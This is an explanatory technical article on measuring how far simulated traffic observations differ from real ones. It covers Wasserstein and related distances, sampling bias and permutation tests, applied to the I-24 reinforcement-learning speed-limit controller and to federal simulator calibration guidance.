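The simplest substitute is to compute a one-dimensional distance for each component by sorting and average the results. Dao and Fern did this for the joint positions, joint velocities and actions of their robot. Sorting is fast enough to repeat thousands of times while an optimiser adjusts the simulator, and one-dimensional distances need fewer samples than a distance in many dimensions. Their most important reason was that they expected their changes to the simulator to affect each joint's own distribution far more than the correlations between joints, which depend largely on the robot's body, its controller and its contacts with the ground.

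That assumption is much less safe on a freeway. Let each observation consist of two speeds, one at a gantry and one at the next gantry upstream, with 0 for slow and 1 for fast. Suppose the simulator produces only the observations (0,0) and (1,1), as in a single long queue that covers both gantries or neither. Suppose the road produces only (0,1) and (1,0), as in a series of short waves. In both data sets each gantry is slow half of the time, so both one-dimensional distances are zero, and so is their average. To turn one set into the other, however, every observation has to move by 1:

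$$W_1 = \frac{d\big((0,0),(0,1)\big) + d\big((1,1),(1,0)\big)}{2} = \frac{1+1}{2} = 1$$

The four points are the corners of a square, which Peyré and Cuturi use as an example of two equally good pairings. The other pairing also gives 1, so 1 is the minimum.

Stop-and-go waves on I-24 probably create a milder form of this difference, which an average of one-dimensional distances would miss. The average can't exceed the joint Euclidean distance on the same scale, so a large average proves a large mismatch, but a small average doesn't rule one out.

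The sliced Wasserstein distance fixes much of this with a moderate amount of computation. It projects all observations onto a line in a random direction, computes the one-dimensional distance there by sorting, and averages over many directions. Along the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1), the simulated points in the example land at 0 and 1.41, while both real points land at 0.71, so the distance is 0.71. The average over all directions is about 0.37, which is well below the joint distance of 1 but not zero.

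The Sinkhorn algorithm keeps the joint problem and solves an approximate version of it. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, credit Marco Cuturi with showing that it makes Wasserstein distances efficient to compute, which brought them into wide use in machine learning. The method adds a term that favours plans in which the probability is spread out:

$$\min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, d(x_i,y_j) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

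The algorithm starts with a table of the values $\exp(-d(x_i,y_j)/\lambda)$. It rescales each row to add up to the corresponding simulated share, then each column to add up to the corresponding real share, and repeats the two steps until both conditions hold. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of observations instead of the cube.

The drawback is a blurred plan. With a very small λ, the average distance moved for the four pairs of speeds is still about 6 mph. With a very large λ, every simulated reading is split equally among all the real readings, and the average rises to 20.6 mph. Comparing the simulated speeds with themselves would then give 17.3 mph instead of zero. The Sinkhorn divergence, which POT also provides, corrects for this by subtracting half the result of comparing each data set with itself. A small λ avoids most of the blur, but according to the guide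 it can cause numerical errors and slow convergence.

### When simulated and real data barely overlap

Several older measures of difference work poorly in the extreme case of domain mismatch, when few real observations coincide with simulated ones.

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For the three speed bands it is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, so 20% of the readings have to change band. How far they move makes no difference, because the total variation distance is a transport cost with a ground distance of 1 between any two different observations.

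The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions:

$$KL(\text{real} \,\|\, \text{sim}) = \sum_k p_{\text{real}}(k) \log \frac{p_{\text{real}}(k)}{p_{\text{sim}}(k)}$$

The divergence for the three bands is 0.157, or 0.121 with the roles reversed, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If some band contains real readings but no simulated ones, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite.

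The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares observations through a kernel, a function that gives two observations a similarity score. With the common Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{\text{sim,sim}} + \overline{k}_{\text{real,real}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{sim,real}}$$

where each bar is an average over all pairs. The bandwidth σ sets how close two observations must be to count as similar.

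Consider a simulator in which every reading is 70 mph, and three roads on which every reading is 71, 50 or 20 mph:

| Measure | Real speed 71 mph | Real speed 50 mph | Real speed 20 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance (W1) | 1 mph | 20 mph | 50 mph |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| MMD, σ = 5 mph | 0.20 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| MMD, σ = 50 mph | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

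Total variation and the Kullback-Leibler divergence give the same value for a harmless difference of 1 mph as for a traffic jam. The usual fix is to sort the readings into bins, as in the table of speed bands, but each added component multiplies the number of bins. Ten bins for each of the four speed and occupancy readings and five for the speed limit make 50,000 combinations. A sample of 1,000 observations leaves at least 98% of these empty, so two samples may share very few bins even when the traffic is similar.

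MMD takes distance into account, but only up to a few times the bandwidth. With σ = 5 mph, it is nearly the same for a difference of 20 mph as for one of 50. Peyré and Cuturi advise matching the bandwidth to the typical spacing of the observations, and they warn that a Gaussian kernel suits data badly if some regions are dense and others sparse. Freeway speeds are like this, clustering tightly in free flow and scattering in the transitions. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), which tunes a simulator for the four-legged robot Spot, measures the gap between simulation and reality with both a Wasserstein distance and MMD. Dao and Fern, working on a similar problem, found they didn't need MMD.

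One weakness of the Wasserstein distance is that it can understate rare, large errors, because it multiplies how far readings move by the fraction that move. Suppose traffic flows at 70 mph in the simulator and on the road, but a fault makes 1% of the real readings 0 mph. W1 is then 0.7 mph, the same as if every real reading were 0.7 mph too high. The uniform error would hardly affect any controller, but a reading of zero could make the policy post a 30 mph limit when traffic is flowing freely. With the 1% fault, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, because the simulator never produced a zero. This is a more useful warning if the concern is whether the policy has trained on such an observation. An engineer who relies on W1 can check for such readings by also counting the real observations that have no simulated observation nearby.

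## How much distance sampling alone produces

Even a perfect simulator would be at a positive Wasserstein distance from the road, because engineers compare samples, and two samples from one distribution almost never coincide. When engineers compare average speeds, sampling errors can be positive or negative, so they cancel over many repetitions. A distance can't be negative, so accidental differences between samples from one distribution make the average distance positive. This average is called the finite-sample bias, and we need to know its size to interpret a measured distance.

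### Two samples from one road

Suppose half of all readings at a sensor are 30 mph and the other half are 70 mph. Two engineers each draw 100 independent readings. If one of them gets 53 slow readings and the other gets 46, then 7% of the readings have to move by 40 mph, and W1 is 2.8 mph. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, derives the average for such two-valued data. With samples of n and m readings, a share θ of fast readings and a gap of g between the two speeds, it is

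$$\mathbb{E}[W_1] \approx g\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,\theta(1-\theta)\,(n+m)}{\pi\, n\, m}}$$

For 100 readings in each sample this is 0.056 of the gap, or about 2.3 mph. Halving it takes 400 readings in each sample.

Similarly, for speeds spread evenly between 0 and 80 mph, the average area between the two cumulative curves is about 0.44/√n of the range, which is 3.5 mph for samples of 100 and 1.1 mph for samples of 1,000. Distances from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable. If one team tests a perfect simulator with 100 readings and another tests it with 1,000, the first will find a distance about three times as large on average.

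Hung also measured the bias by simulation. He drew pairs of samples from the same uniform distribution in one, two and three dimensions, using seven sample sizes from 20 to 2,000 and repeating each 1,000 times. The average distance was positive in every case. It shrank as the samples grew and rose with each added dimension. The bias was larger for W2 than for W1.

### Why more components make it worse

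Imagine 1,000 observations spread evenly over a space in which every component runs from 0 to 1. With one component, neighbouring observations are about 0.001 apart. The distance between two samples then comes mostly from chance surpluses, such as a few too many slow readings in one of them. With five components, each observation has a thousandth of the volume to itself, and a five-dimensional cube of that volume has sides of

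$$1000^{-1/5} \approx 0.25$$

Even the best plan has to move a typical observation a distance of this order, because the other sample has nothing closer.

Dudley proved in 1968 that this reasoning gives the correct rate. As Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, recount, the average W1 between a sample of n independent observations and the distribution P that they came from satisfies

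$$c\,n^{-1/d} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\hat P_n, P)\big] \;\le\; C\,n^{-1/d} \qquad (d > 2)$$

for continuous data within a bounded region of d dimensions. The constants c and C don't depend on n. Two samples of the same size are on average between one and two times as far from each other as each is from P, so the same rate applies to them.

For observations spread evenly over such a cube, Wang (2026), in *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures*, lists the rate in every dimension. Inserting n = 1,000 gives the following factors:

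| Components | Rate | Factor at n = 1,000 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.03 | 4 times |
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}\sqrt{\log n}$ | 0.08 | about 5 times |
| 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.10 | 8 times |
| 4 | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.18 | 16 times |
| 5 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 0.25 | 32 times |

Halving the sampling error of 1,000 five-component observations would require 32,000 observations, and the exact solver would then take roughly 30,000 times as long.

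The factor of 0.25 describes only how the error shrinks, and the error's size also depends on the constants. For evenly spread data, we can find a minimum. A transport plan must move each observation at least as far as its nearest neighbour in the other sample, and with 1,000 observations in five dimensions that distance averages at least 0.16. On a scale where 80 mph counts as 1, two samples from the same road would differ by the equivalent of at least about 13 mph in one speed.

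Real gantry observations are not spread evenly, and their bias is probably much smaller. Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be well below the number of components. The neighbour's limit has only five possible values, so at most four components vary continuously. Speed and occupancy at one sensor are also closely related. If speed determined occupancy exactly, only the two speeds would vary independently, and the rate would be close to the one for two components.

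Real occupancy scatters around that relationship. When observations are few, the scatter is small compared with the gaps between them, and the data behave as if they had fewer dimensions. With more observations, the scatter starts to matter and the error falls more slowly. Weed and Bach prove that such changes in rate occur. An engineer therefore can't extrapolate the error at 100,000 observations from how fast it falls between 100 and 1,000.

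The bias can also be large when the values are discrete. Hung considers K equally likely categories, each at distance 1 from every other. If K is far larger than the sample sizes, the two samples share few categories, and the distance between them is close to its maximum of 1 even though both come from the same distribution.

### The permutation test

Since the bias depends on the sample sizes, the ground distance and the shape of the data, no general table can supply it. A permutation test estimates it from the data themselves:

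1. Compute the distance between the simulated and the real sample.
2. Put all observations into one pool and remove the labels "simulated" and "real".
3. Deal the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the distance between them.
4. Repeat the third step many times.
5. Find the share of these distances that are at least as large as the original one.

That share is the p-value. If both samples came from one distribution and the observations were independent, every assignment of the labels would be equally likely, and the true labels would give a distance in the largest 5% at most 5% of the time. The shuffled groups are the same sizes as the original groups and come from the same pooled data, so their distances contain the same kind of bias.

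The Wasserstein distance between the four simulated and four real speeds in the previous section (30, 50, 68 and 70 mph against 20, 45, 60 and 71 mph) was 6 mph. There are 70 ways to split eight readings into two labelled groups of four. The average distance over all 70 splits is 13.1 mph, and none gives less than 6 mph. The p-value is therefore 1, and the 6 mph distance is no evidence of a mismatch.

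If the same eight speeds had instead been split into 60, 68, 70 and 71 mph in the simulator and 20, 30, 45 and 50 mph on the road, the distance would be 31 mph. Of the 70 possible splits, only this one and the same split with the groups swapped give a distance that large. The p-value would therefore be 2/70, or about 0.03, which is the lowest possible with four readings in each group.

Larger samples have too many splits to list, so a program draws B of them at random and computes

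$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled distances} \ge \text{observed distance}\}}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 accounts for the true labelling, which is also one of the possible labellings. If 9 of 999 shuffled distances are at least as large as the observed distance, p is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01.

The average shuffled distance also gives a baseline, and Hung suggests reporting how far the observed distance exceeds it. But he warns that this excess is not an unbiased estimate of the true distance. If every simulated speed is lower than every real one, W1 equals the difference between the two averages. Sampling errors cancel in that difference, so there is no bias to remove, and subtracting the baseline makes the result too small.

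### How well the test works

Hung checked the test on data from known distributions, with 500 shuffles per test and a 5% threshold. When both groups came from the same distribution, the false positive rate was 4.4% for uniform data in two dimensions, 4.8% for skewed data and 5.1% for sparse categorical data. The categorical data imitated survey choices among 729 possible profiles, with 1,000 observations in each group. All three rates differ from 5% by no more than chance would explain over 1,000 runs.

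When one group was shifted by 5% of the range in both dimensions, the test detected the shift in 25% of runs. It detected a 10% shift in 83% of runs. A high p-value can therefore mean that the samples were too small to show a real mismatch. A low p-value is little guide to the size of the mismatch, since no simulator matches a road exactly and a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial difference.

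Two common alternatives are less reliable. One is the bootstrap, which draws new samples, with replacement, from each original sample separately. Researchers often use it to put an uncertainty range around a distance, but the new samples retain the accidental differences between the original ones, so the range can lie entirely above zero even when both samples have the same source.

The other alternative is to split one data set in half and use the distance between the halves as a baseline. Hung shows that, for two-valued data, this baseline is correct only when the comparison sample is a third as large as the data set. With 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated readings, the true sampling noise is about 0.71 times the split-half value, so the baseline is too high. With 1,000 real and 100 simulated readings, the noise is 1.66 times the split-half value, and an engineer would mistake some of it for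 a mismatch.

### A test with sliced distances

The permutation test controls false alarms in any number of dimensions, but in many dimensions the large bias can hide a real difference. Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, combine the same shuffling with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages one-dimensional distances over random directions. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the order of the projected observations, so they need sorting only once per direction.

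The rate of false alarms provably stays at or below the chosen threshold for every sample size, provided that the observations are exchangeable when there is no difference, meaning that shuffling the labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In 2,000 trials with samples of only 50 observations in 60 dimensions, the measured rate was between 4.8% and 5.0% at a threshold of 5%.

They also prove that, with about as many directions as observations, the test reliably detects differences above a size that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. No test can achieve a faster rate for bounded data. However, the guarantee applies to the sliced distance, which can be much smaller than the joint distance. In the earlier example of one long queue against a series of short waves, the joint distance was 1 and the sliced distance about 0.37.

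MMD was more powerful than Tran and Schreuder's test in some experiments. When they compared points on the surface of a five-dimensional ball with points throughout it, their test did much better than MMD with a Gaussian kernel but worse than MMD with a Laplace kernel. Their test also did worse than MMD when the two distributions differed only in their averages. Its practical advantage is that the user doesn't have to choose a kernel or bandwidth.

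### Readings that are not independent

These guarantees all assume independent observations, and those on I-24 are far from independent. The controller averages over 90 seconds but decides every 30 seconds, so two consecutive readings share two of their three radar reports. Even if traffic changed completely at random every 30 seconds, consecutive readings would have a correlation of about two thirds. At any one moment, most speed and occupancy readings appear in two observations, once as a gantry's own and once as its downstream neighbour's. A queue also lasts for many decisions and often covers several gantries.

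An extreme example shows what this does to the permutation test. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether traffic moves at 30 mph or 70 mph all day. If all 100 readings are 30 mph on Monday and all 100 are 70 mph on Tuesday, the distance between the two days is 40 mph. Shuffling the 200 individual readings gives distances of about 2.3 mph on average. With 999 shuffles, the p-value is almost certainly 0.001, the lowest possible, although the same coin determined the speed on both days. Two days differ half the time, so the test gives a false alarm for 50% of pairs instead of 5%.

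Each shuffled group mixes readings from both days, so the groups are far more alike than two real days are. This effect is weaker but still present in ordinary traffic. Shuffling single readings treats the 2,880 decisions in a day as independent evidence, and so overstates the significance of any difference.

Wang provides a measure of how much information dependent readings contain. His result applies to Markov processes, in which the present state contains everything that matters for the future. If the process has settled into its long-run distribution P and its memory fades exponentially, the average squared sliced distance between n successive states and P satisfies

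$$\mathbb{E}\big[SW_1^2\big] \le \frac{C\,K_0}{n}, \qquad K_0 = 1 + 2c_0 \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} e^{-\kappa_0 i}$$

Here κ₀ is the rate at which dependence decays per step, c₀ sets its initial strength, and C depends only on P. The sliced distance itself therefore still shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, as it does for independent data, but dependence increases the error through K₀.

Suppose the correlation between readings starts at 1 and falls by 5% every 30 seconds, so it halves in about seven minutes. With c₀ = 1, K₀ is 39. In this bound, 1,000 successive readings count as about 26 independent ones, and a full day of 2,880 readings counts as about 74. If congestion takes an hour to fade instead of a few minutes, K₀ is several times larger.

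For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, Wang cites rates for diffusions, random processes that move continuously. Under continuous observation for a time $t$, the error in five dimensions shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$. Those rates don't apply directly to a gantry that receives one averaged reading every 30 seconds.

Freeway traffic also doesn't meet Wang's conditions exactly. It follows a daily cycle, so its distribution differs between 7 am and noon, and weather or roadworks can affect a whole day. His theorem describes how fast a sample approaches its long-run distribution, and it gives no false-alarm rates for permutation tests on dependent data.

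A team could reduce the problem by keeping only one reading every half hour, but readings from one day would still share that day's weather and crashes. It is better to shuffle units that are close to independent. For surveys in which each person answers several questions, Hung advises keeping each person's answers together when shuffling. In traffic, this means shuffling whole days and whole simulation runs. That leaves far fewer units to shuffle. With four real days and four simulated runs, the lowest possible p-value is again 2/70, however many readings each day contains.

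## The I-24 measurement: ten simulated runs against ten real days

In the field-deployment paper, Zhang and colleagues compared whole days with whole simulation runs, so their data are structured for a permutation test on days. They found that simulated observations were further from real ones than real days were from each other. An unrealistic simulator could cause this, but so could several other things.

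### Twenty sets of observations

The team ran ten "random experiments" in the simulator and drew 1,000 observations at random from each. They also drew 1,000 observations from the westbound peak hour on each of ten random days. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between every two of these 20 sets, which makes 190 pairs:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Two simulated runs | 45 | Very close to each other |
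| Two real days | 45 | The distribution shifts from day to day |
| One run and one day | 100 | Further apart than pairs in either other group |

The paper presents the distances as a heatmap, a 20-by-20 grid in which each cell's colour represents a distance. It gives no values for individual pairs, either in a table or in the text. Readers can therefore see the order of the three groups, but not whether the simulated runs are slightly or many times further from the real days than the real days are from each other.

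The simulated observations came from the test environment, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a model of the whole westbound corridor with a sensor up to 0.2 miles downstream of each gantry. The policy had trained in a different scenario, a seven-mile stretch. The heatmap therefore doesn't show how far the real observations are from those the policy trained on, and that distance may well be larger. Adding ten runs of the training scenario as a third group would have measured it.

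"Peak hour" is also imprecise. In a later analysis, the team counts 6 to 10 am as the morning peak, while its code page, Lab-Work's *marl-vsl-controller*, uses "peak hour" for 5 to 10 am. The 34 westbound gantries receive 4,080 observations in one hour and 20,400 in five, so each real set is a sample of 5% to 25% of the observations, depending on the window's length. A longer window includes more free-flowing traffic before and after the jam. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation, an earlier simulation study by the team covered 7:50 to 10:00 am. If the ten runs were that short and the real windows lasted five hours, the proportions of slow and fast readings would differ even with a perfect simulator.

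### Why day-to-day distance is the right yardstick

When every component runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.12 between simulator and road has to be judged against the typical distance between two real days. If real days are typically 0.10 apart, the simulator is only slightly farther from the road than one real day is from another, but if they are 0.02 apart, it is six times as far.

The two distances can be compared because they depend on the same choices. Doubling the scale of every component doubles both distances and leaves their ratio unchanged, but changing the scale of only one component can change the ratio.

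Any controller used on a real road already has to cope with traffic that varies from day to day. If a simulated run were no further from Tuesday's traffic than Monday's is, an engineer who had only the distances could not tell the run from a real day.

The distance between real days is an imperfect yardstick for the simulator, because two equal distances can represent different changes. Real days may differ from each other mainly in how long the jam lasts, while the simulator may differ from all of them in how often it produces speeds between jam and free flow. A policy that handles longer or shorter jams may still fail when those intermediate speeds become more or less common.

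Sampling error affects all three groups of pairs, since every set has 1,000 observations. The effect is unequal because the finite-sample bias is larger when readings are more widely spread. The team could estimate this bias by drawing a second 1,000 observations from each day and run and measuring the distance between the two samples. Those distances could replace the zeros on the heatmap's diagonal, where each set is compared with itself.

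### Shuffling whole days and whole runs

A single number can summarise the heatmap. Take the mean distance of the mixed pairs and subtract the average of the two within-group means:

$$C = \bar d_{\text{mixed}} - \frac{\bar d_{\text{sim}} + \bar d_{\text{real}}}{2}$$

In a simplified example, all readings within a run or day are the same. The three runs have speeds of 50, 51 and 52 mph, and the three days have speeds of 40, 44 and 48 mph. The mean distance is 1.3 mph between runs, 5.3 mph between days and 7 mph between a run and a day, so C = 7 − (1.3 + 5.3)/2 = 3.7 mph.

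A permutation test then reassigns the labels "simulated" and "real" to whole sets. Six sets can be split into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways. Only the true split and the same split with the labels swapped give a contrast of 3.7 mph or more, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

With ten runs and ten days, the number of relabelings is

$$\binom{20}{10} = \frac{20!}{10!\,10!} = 184{,}756$$

A computer can go through all the relabelings in seconds, because each one only changes which of the 190 stored Wasserstein distances count as mixed. Since the two groups are the same size and the sum of all 190 distances is fixed, C rises exactly when the mean mixed distance rises.

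Zhang and colleagues didn't report a permutation test, and running one requires the 190 pairwise distances. However, if each of the 100 distances between a simulated run and a real day exceeds all 90 others, the true labels give the largest possible contrast, and the p-value is 2/184,756, or about 1 in 92,000. The researchers don't state whether this ordering holds for every pair or only on average.

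Even a p-value that low could overstate the evidence, because the test treats the ten runs as ten separate mornings. If the runs all used the same demand and differed only in the random numbers that drive individual vehicles, they are closer to ten copies of one morning. The test would then compare one independent simulated condition with ten real days. The label "simulated" could go to any of those 11, so the lowest possible p-value would be 1/11, or about 0.09.

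### Simulated runs that vary too little

The simulated runs are about as close to each other as traffic engineers would expect. Wunderlich, Vasudevan and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III*, the Federal Highway Administration's guidance on microsimulation, explain that changing the random numbers alters things such as lane changes and when vehicles enter. They call the resulting variation "markedly low" compared with the effects of changes in demand or weather, which the software doesn't vary by itself. If ten runs with the same inputs differ greatly, they advise looking for a coding error or an artificial gridlock.

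Their worked example, set in the invented Alligator City, shows a smaller contrast when conditions are held fixed. The travel time at the height of the peak has a standard deviation of 1.46 minutes across four runs with different random numbers, and about 2.2 minutes across 12 mornings of the same type. Much of the difference between simulated and real variation may therefore come from mixing different types of day.

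Low variation in the simulator also affects the contrast C. Suppose average speeds on real mornings are spread evenly between 30 and 70 mph, and the simulator always gives 50. On average, two real mornings differ by 13.3 mph, and a simulated morning differs from a real one by 10 mph. C is 10 − 6.7 = 3.3 mph, even though the simulated speed is at the centre of the real range. A positive contrast can therefore mean that simulated speeds are centred in the wrong place or that they vary too little. A team should report the three means as well as C.

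Those means show that the I-24 result can't come only from too little variation around the right average. Suppose a simulator returned the pooled observations of all ten real days on every run. One could turn the pool into Tuesday's traffic by moving each day's tenth of it separately, and Tuesday's own tenth would not have to move. The average distance from the pool to a real day would therefore be at most nine tenths of the average distance between two real days. The I-24 simulator was instead further from the real days, on average, than they were from each other.

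The published pattern could still come from one unusual scenario. If the simulator in the speed example always gave 70 mph, it would match the fastest real morning perfectly, but its average distance from all the mornings would be 20 mph, well above the average of 13.3 mph between two real mornings. Similarly, a simulator that perfectly reproduced one exceptionally busy morning on I-24 could produce the published pattern.

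### One number for demand, sensors and guards

Each mixed distance combines the effects of demand, driver behaviour, sensor processing and the safety guards. Their sizes can't be read from the total, but the direct effect of the guards has an upper limit. The speed-matching guard, the only one whose corrections reach the next gantry's observation, changed 7.3% of decisions in the westbound peak over the first six months, according to Zhang and colleagues. If every change were one 10 mph step, which counts as 0.25 on a scale from 30 to 70 mph, the guard could directly add at most

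$$0.073 \times 0.25 \approx 0.018$$

to the distance, as much as an error of about 1.5 mph in every reading of one speed on an 80 mph range. Further changes follow when the upstream gantries respond. Whether 0.018 is large or small depends on the values in the heatmap.

Pooling also discards where and when each observation was made, because the observation doesn't include the gantry's position or the hour. A simulator could therefore put the queue at the wrong junction at the wrong time and still have a distance of zero if the same combinations of readings occurred equally often.

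### What ten days may leave out

If a condition occurs on one day in 20, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of ten random days will include it. For a condition that occurs on one day in ten, the chance is 35%. Slowdowns from crashes and other incidents are too common on I-24 to be missing from the ten days, but a closed carriageway or an ice storm could easily be missing. Adding a day with one of these rare events would probably raise the average distance between real days and make the simulator look better by comparison.

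The field-deployment paper doesn't give the dates of the ten days or state whether weekends were eligible. Its other operating data run from 8 March to 24 April 2024, and if the ten days came from that period, they include neither midwinter nor summer. The period has 34 weekdays and 14 weekend days, so ten days drawn at random would include about three weekend days. With three, 21 of the 45 real pairs would match a weekend day with a weekday, and nearly half of the distances between real days would measure the difference between commuting and weekend traffic.

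Texas applies the federal guidance but sets a much higher minimum. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Calibration Criteria Calculations Example* calls for at least 100 days of data before engineers sort the days into types. With 100 days, the chance of missing a condition that occurs on one day in 20 falls to 0.6%.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of demand, the team could simulate one run per real day, using that day's vehicle counts. If demand matters, each run should be closer to its own day than to the other nine. A permutation test could check this by shuffling the pairings of runs and days, of which there are 10! = 3,628,800. The remaining distance between a run and its own day would come from drivers, sensors and guards.

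The team could easily isolate the effect of data preparation by processing the existing simulated readings the same way as the radar data and measuring the distance again.

Computing the distance separately for each of the five inputs would show which differ most between the simulated and real data. If the distance were large for the neighbour's limit and small for the speeds, engineers should look at the chain of gantries before adjusting the simulated drivers. They should also recompute the joint distance with one input left out at a time, because separate distances miss differences in how the inputs combine.

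An open-loop replay would help isolate the effect of the guards. The team would feed recorded speeds and occupancies through the policy twice, once with the guards on and once with them off. Because the traffic is identical in both replays, any difference in the neighbour's limits would come from the guards. A replay can't show how drivers would have reacted to the other limits. Zhang and colleagues have released the algorithm with the inputs and outputs of one morning, so outsiders could already try this for Monday 22 April 2024. One morning of data isn't enough to recompute any distance between days, and the 2025 paper, which covers six months of operation, doesn't repeat the measurement.

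Finally, the day-to-day distance should be computed separately for each kind of day. Comparing Mondays with Mondays and Fridays with Fridays would remove the weekly cycle, and separating mornings with and without a major incident would remove another large source of variation. If the simulator represents an ordinary Monday, other ordinary Mondays are the fairest comparison. Splitting the data this way requires far more than ten days, since ten random weekdays include only about two Mondays.

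### How federal guidance judges a simulator

Wunderlich and colleagues also judge a simulator against the spread of real days, but they compare travel times and flows through bottlenecks, while the I-24 team compared controller inputs. They wrote their 2019 update to end the practice of building one "average" day from scattered data and discarding days with incidents or bad weather. The method is required in Texas for all projects related to the Federal Highway Administration, according to TxDOT's *Calibration*.

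The method begins by sorting days into types. Each day becomes a list of numbers, such as demand, rainfall, incident severity and travel times, each scaled from 0 to 1. A clustering algorithm groups days that are a short Euclidean distance apart. For each group, engineers choose the real day closest to the group's average and adjust the simulator to reproduce it. The average itself would be a poor target, because averaging a morning that had a crash with one that didn't creates a moderate jam that never happened.

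The engineers then compare simulated and real values in 15-minute intervals. Let $c_r(t)$ be the travel time on the representative day, $\tilde c(t)$ the simulated one and σ(t) the standard deviation across the group. A single run must meet four criteria for every chosen measure:

1. At least 95% of simulated values lie within 1.96σ(t) of the representative day, or all but one if there are fewer than 20 intervals.
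2. At least two thirds lie within σ(t), including the values at two critical times, which for travel time are the two worst peaks.
3. The average absolute error is no larger than the average difference between the representative day and the other days in its group.
4. The average error, with its sign, is no larger than a third of that difference.

The rule for absolute error is very close to the comparison in the heatmap. For $N_T$ intervals and N days in the group it reads

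$$\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{t} \left|c_r(t) - \tilde c(t)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \ne r} \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{t} \left|c_r(t) - c_i(t)\right|$$

The left side is a distance between simulation and reality, and the right side is an average distance between real days. The simulator would fail the same rule on the average distances from I-24, but the rule wasn't designed for that quantity, and the ten days may be of several types. Days of one type are more alike, so sorting them by type would make the limit stricter, though it might also reduce the distance between the simulation and the type of day it represents.

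In the Alligator City example, the simulated travel times differ from those of the representative morning by 1.1 minutes on average, within the limit of 1.84 minutes. They also satisfy both rules on outlying values. But the simulator fails because its travel times are on average 1.0 minutes too long, which exceeds the 0.61-minute limit for signed error. A Wasserstein distance has no sign, so the heatmap can't show that simulated times are consistently too long.

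The guidance also detects errors in timing. If a simulator reproduced the representative morning in Alligator City with its 17 travel times in reverse order, the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real times would be zero, but the average absolute error would be 3.9 minutes, more than twice the limit.

A simulator could pass all four criteria and still give a controller the wrong inputs. Its travel times could be correct even if its occupancies were wrong or a sensor averaged over 90 seconds instead of 60.

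| | I-24 measurement | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Five controller inputs, taken jointly | Travel time or speed, and bottleneck flow or duration |
| Time and place | Pooled | 15-minute intervals, chosen routes and bottlenecks |
| Real days | Ten random days | Days of one type, with one representative |
| Simulated runs | Ten | One per type of day |
| Pass mark | None | Four criteria based on real variation |

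Engineers could combine the two approaches by sorting real days into types, simulating each type with its own demand and weather, and computing Wasserstein distances only within a type. A permutation test would swap the labels "simulated" and "real" only between sets of the same type, so that differences in demand or weather between types wouldn't be mistaken for simulator errors. With three types, each with five real days and five separately configured runs, there would be 252³, or about 16 million, possible relabelings.

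## How the I-24 controller performed on the road

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the learned policy "demonstrates a robust performance", although the simulated observations were further from the real ones than real days were from each other. Their evidence was the share of decisions that the safety guards left unchanged, which measures only how often the policy's outputs met the operating rules. Later evaluations provide some evidence on warnings and crashes.

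### How often the guards left the policy alone

In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues repeat the count for 34 million decisions between 8 March and 8 September 2024:

| Decisions left unchanged | Westbound, all day | Westbound peak | Eastbound, all day | Eastbound peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gantries with a 70 mph maximum | 98.4% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |
| All gantries | 81.3% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 84.4% |

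Publicity for the system uses the 98% figure, which Gigax calls "98% effectiveness" in *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*. But the team measured the Wasserstein distance in the westbound peak, when the guards changed 7.0% of decisions, over four times the all-day rate. For most of the day, traffic flows freely, the policy outputs 70 mph, and the guards have nothing to correct. If each peak lasts four hours, about 73% of westbound overrides and 94% of eastbound ones happen at peak times.

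The second row is lower because it includes the gantries with a legal maximum below 70 mph. Excluding these gantries is reasonable when judging how well the policy responds to traffic. However, the lower maximums are also one of the differences between training and the road, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention excluding these gantries when measuring the distance.

The guards can leave a poor decision unchanged. The speed-matching guard acts only when the policy chooses 30 or 70 mph, so a policy that always chose 40 mph at every gantry would pass all the guards and score 100%. An override also doesn't always mean the policy made a mistake. Between 30 and 35 mph, the speed-matching guard replaces the 30 that the policy learned to post from the training reward.

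Neither paper reports how often the same guards would override the controller in the simulator, so we can't tell whether the mismatch affected the override rate. If the guards also left the controller's output unchanged 93% of the time in the simulator, the move to the road made no difference on this measure. If they left it unchanged 99.9% of the time, they intervened 70 times as often on the road.

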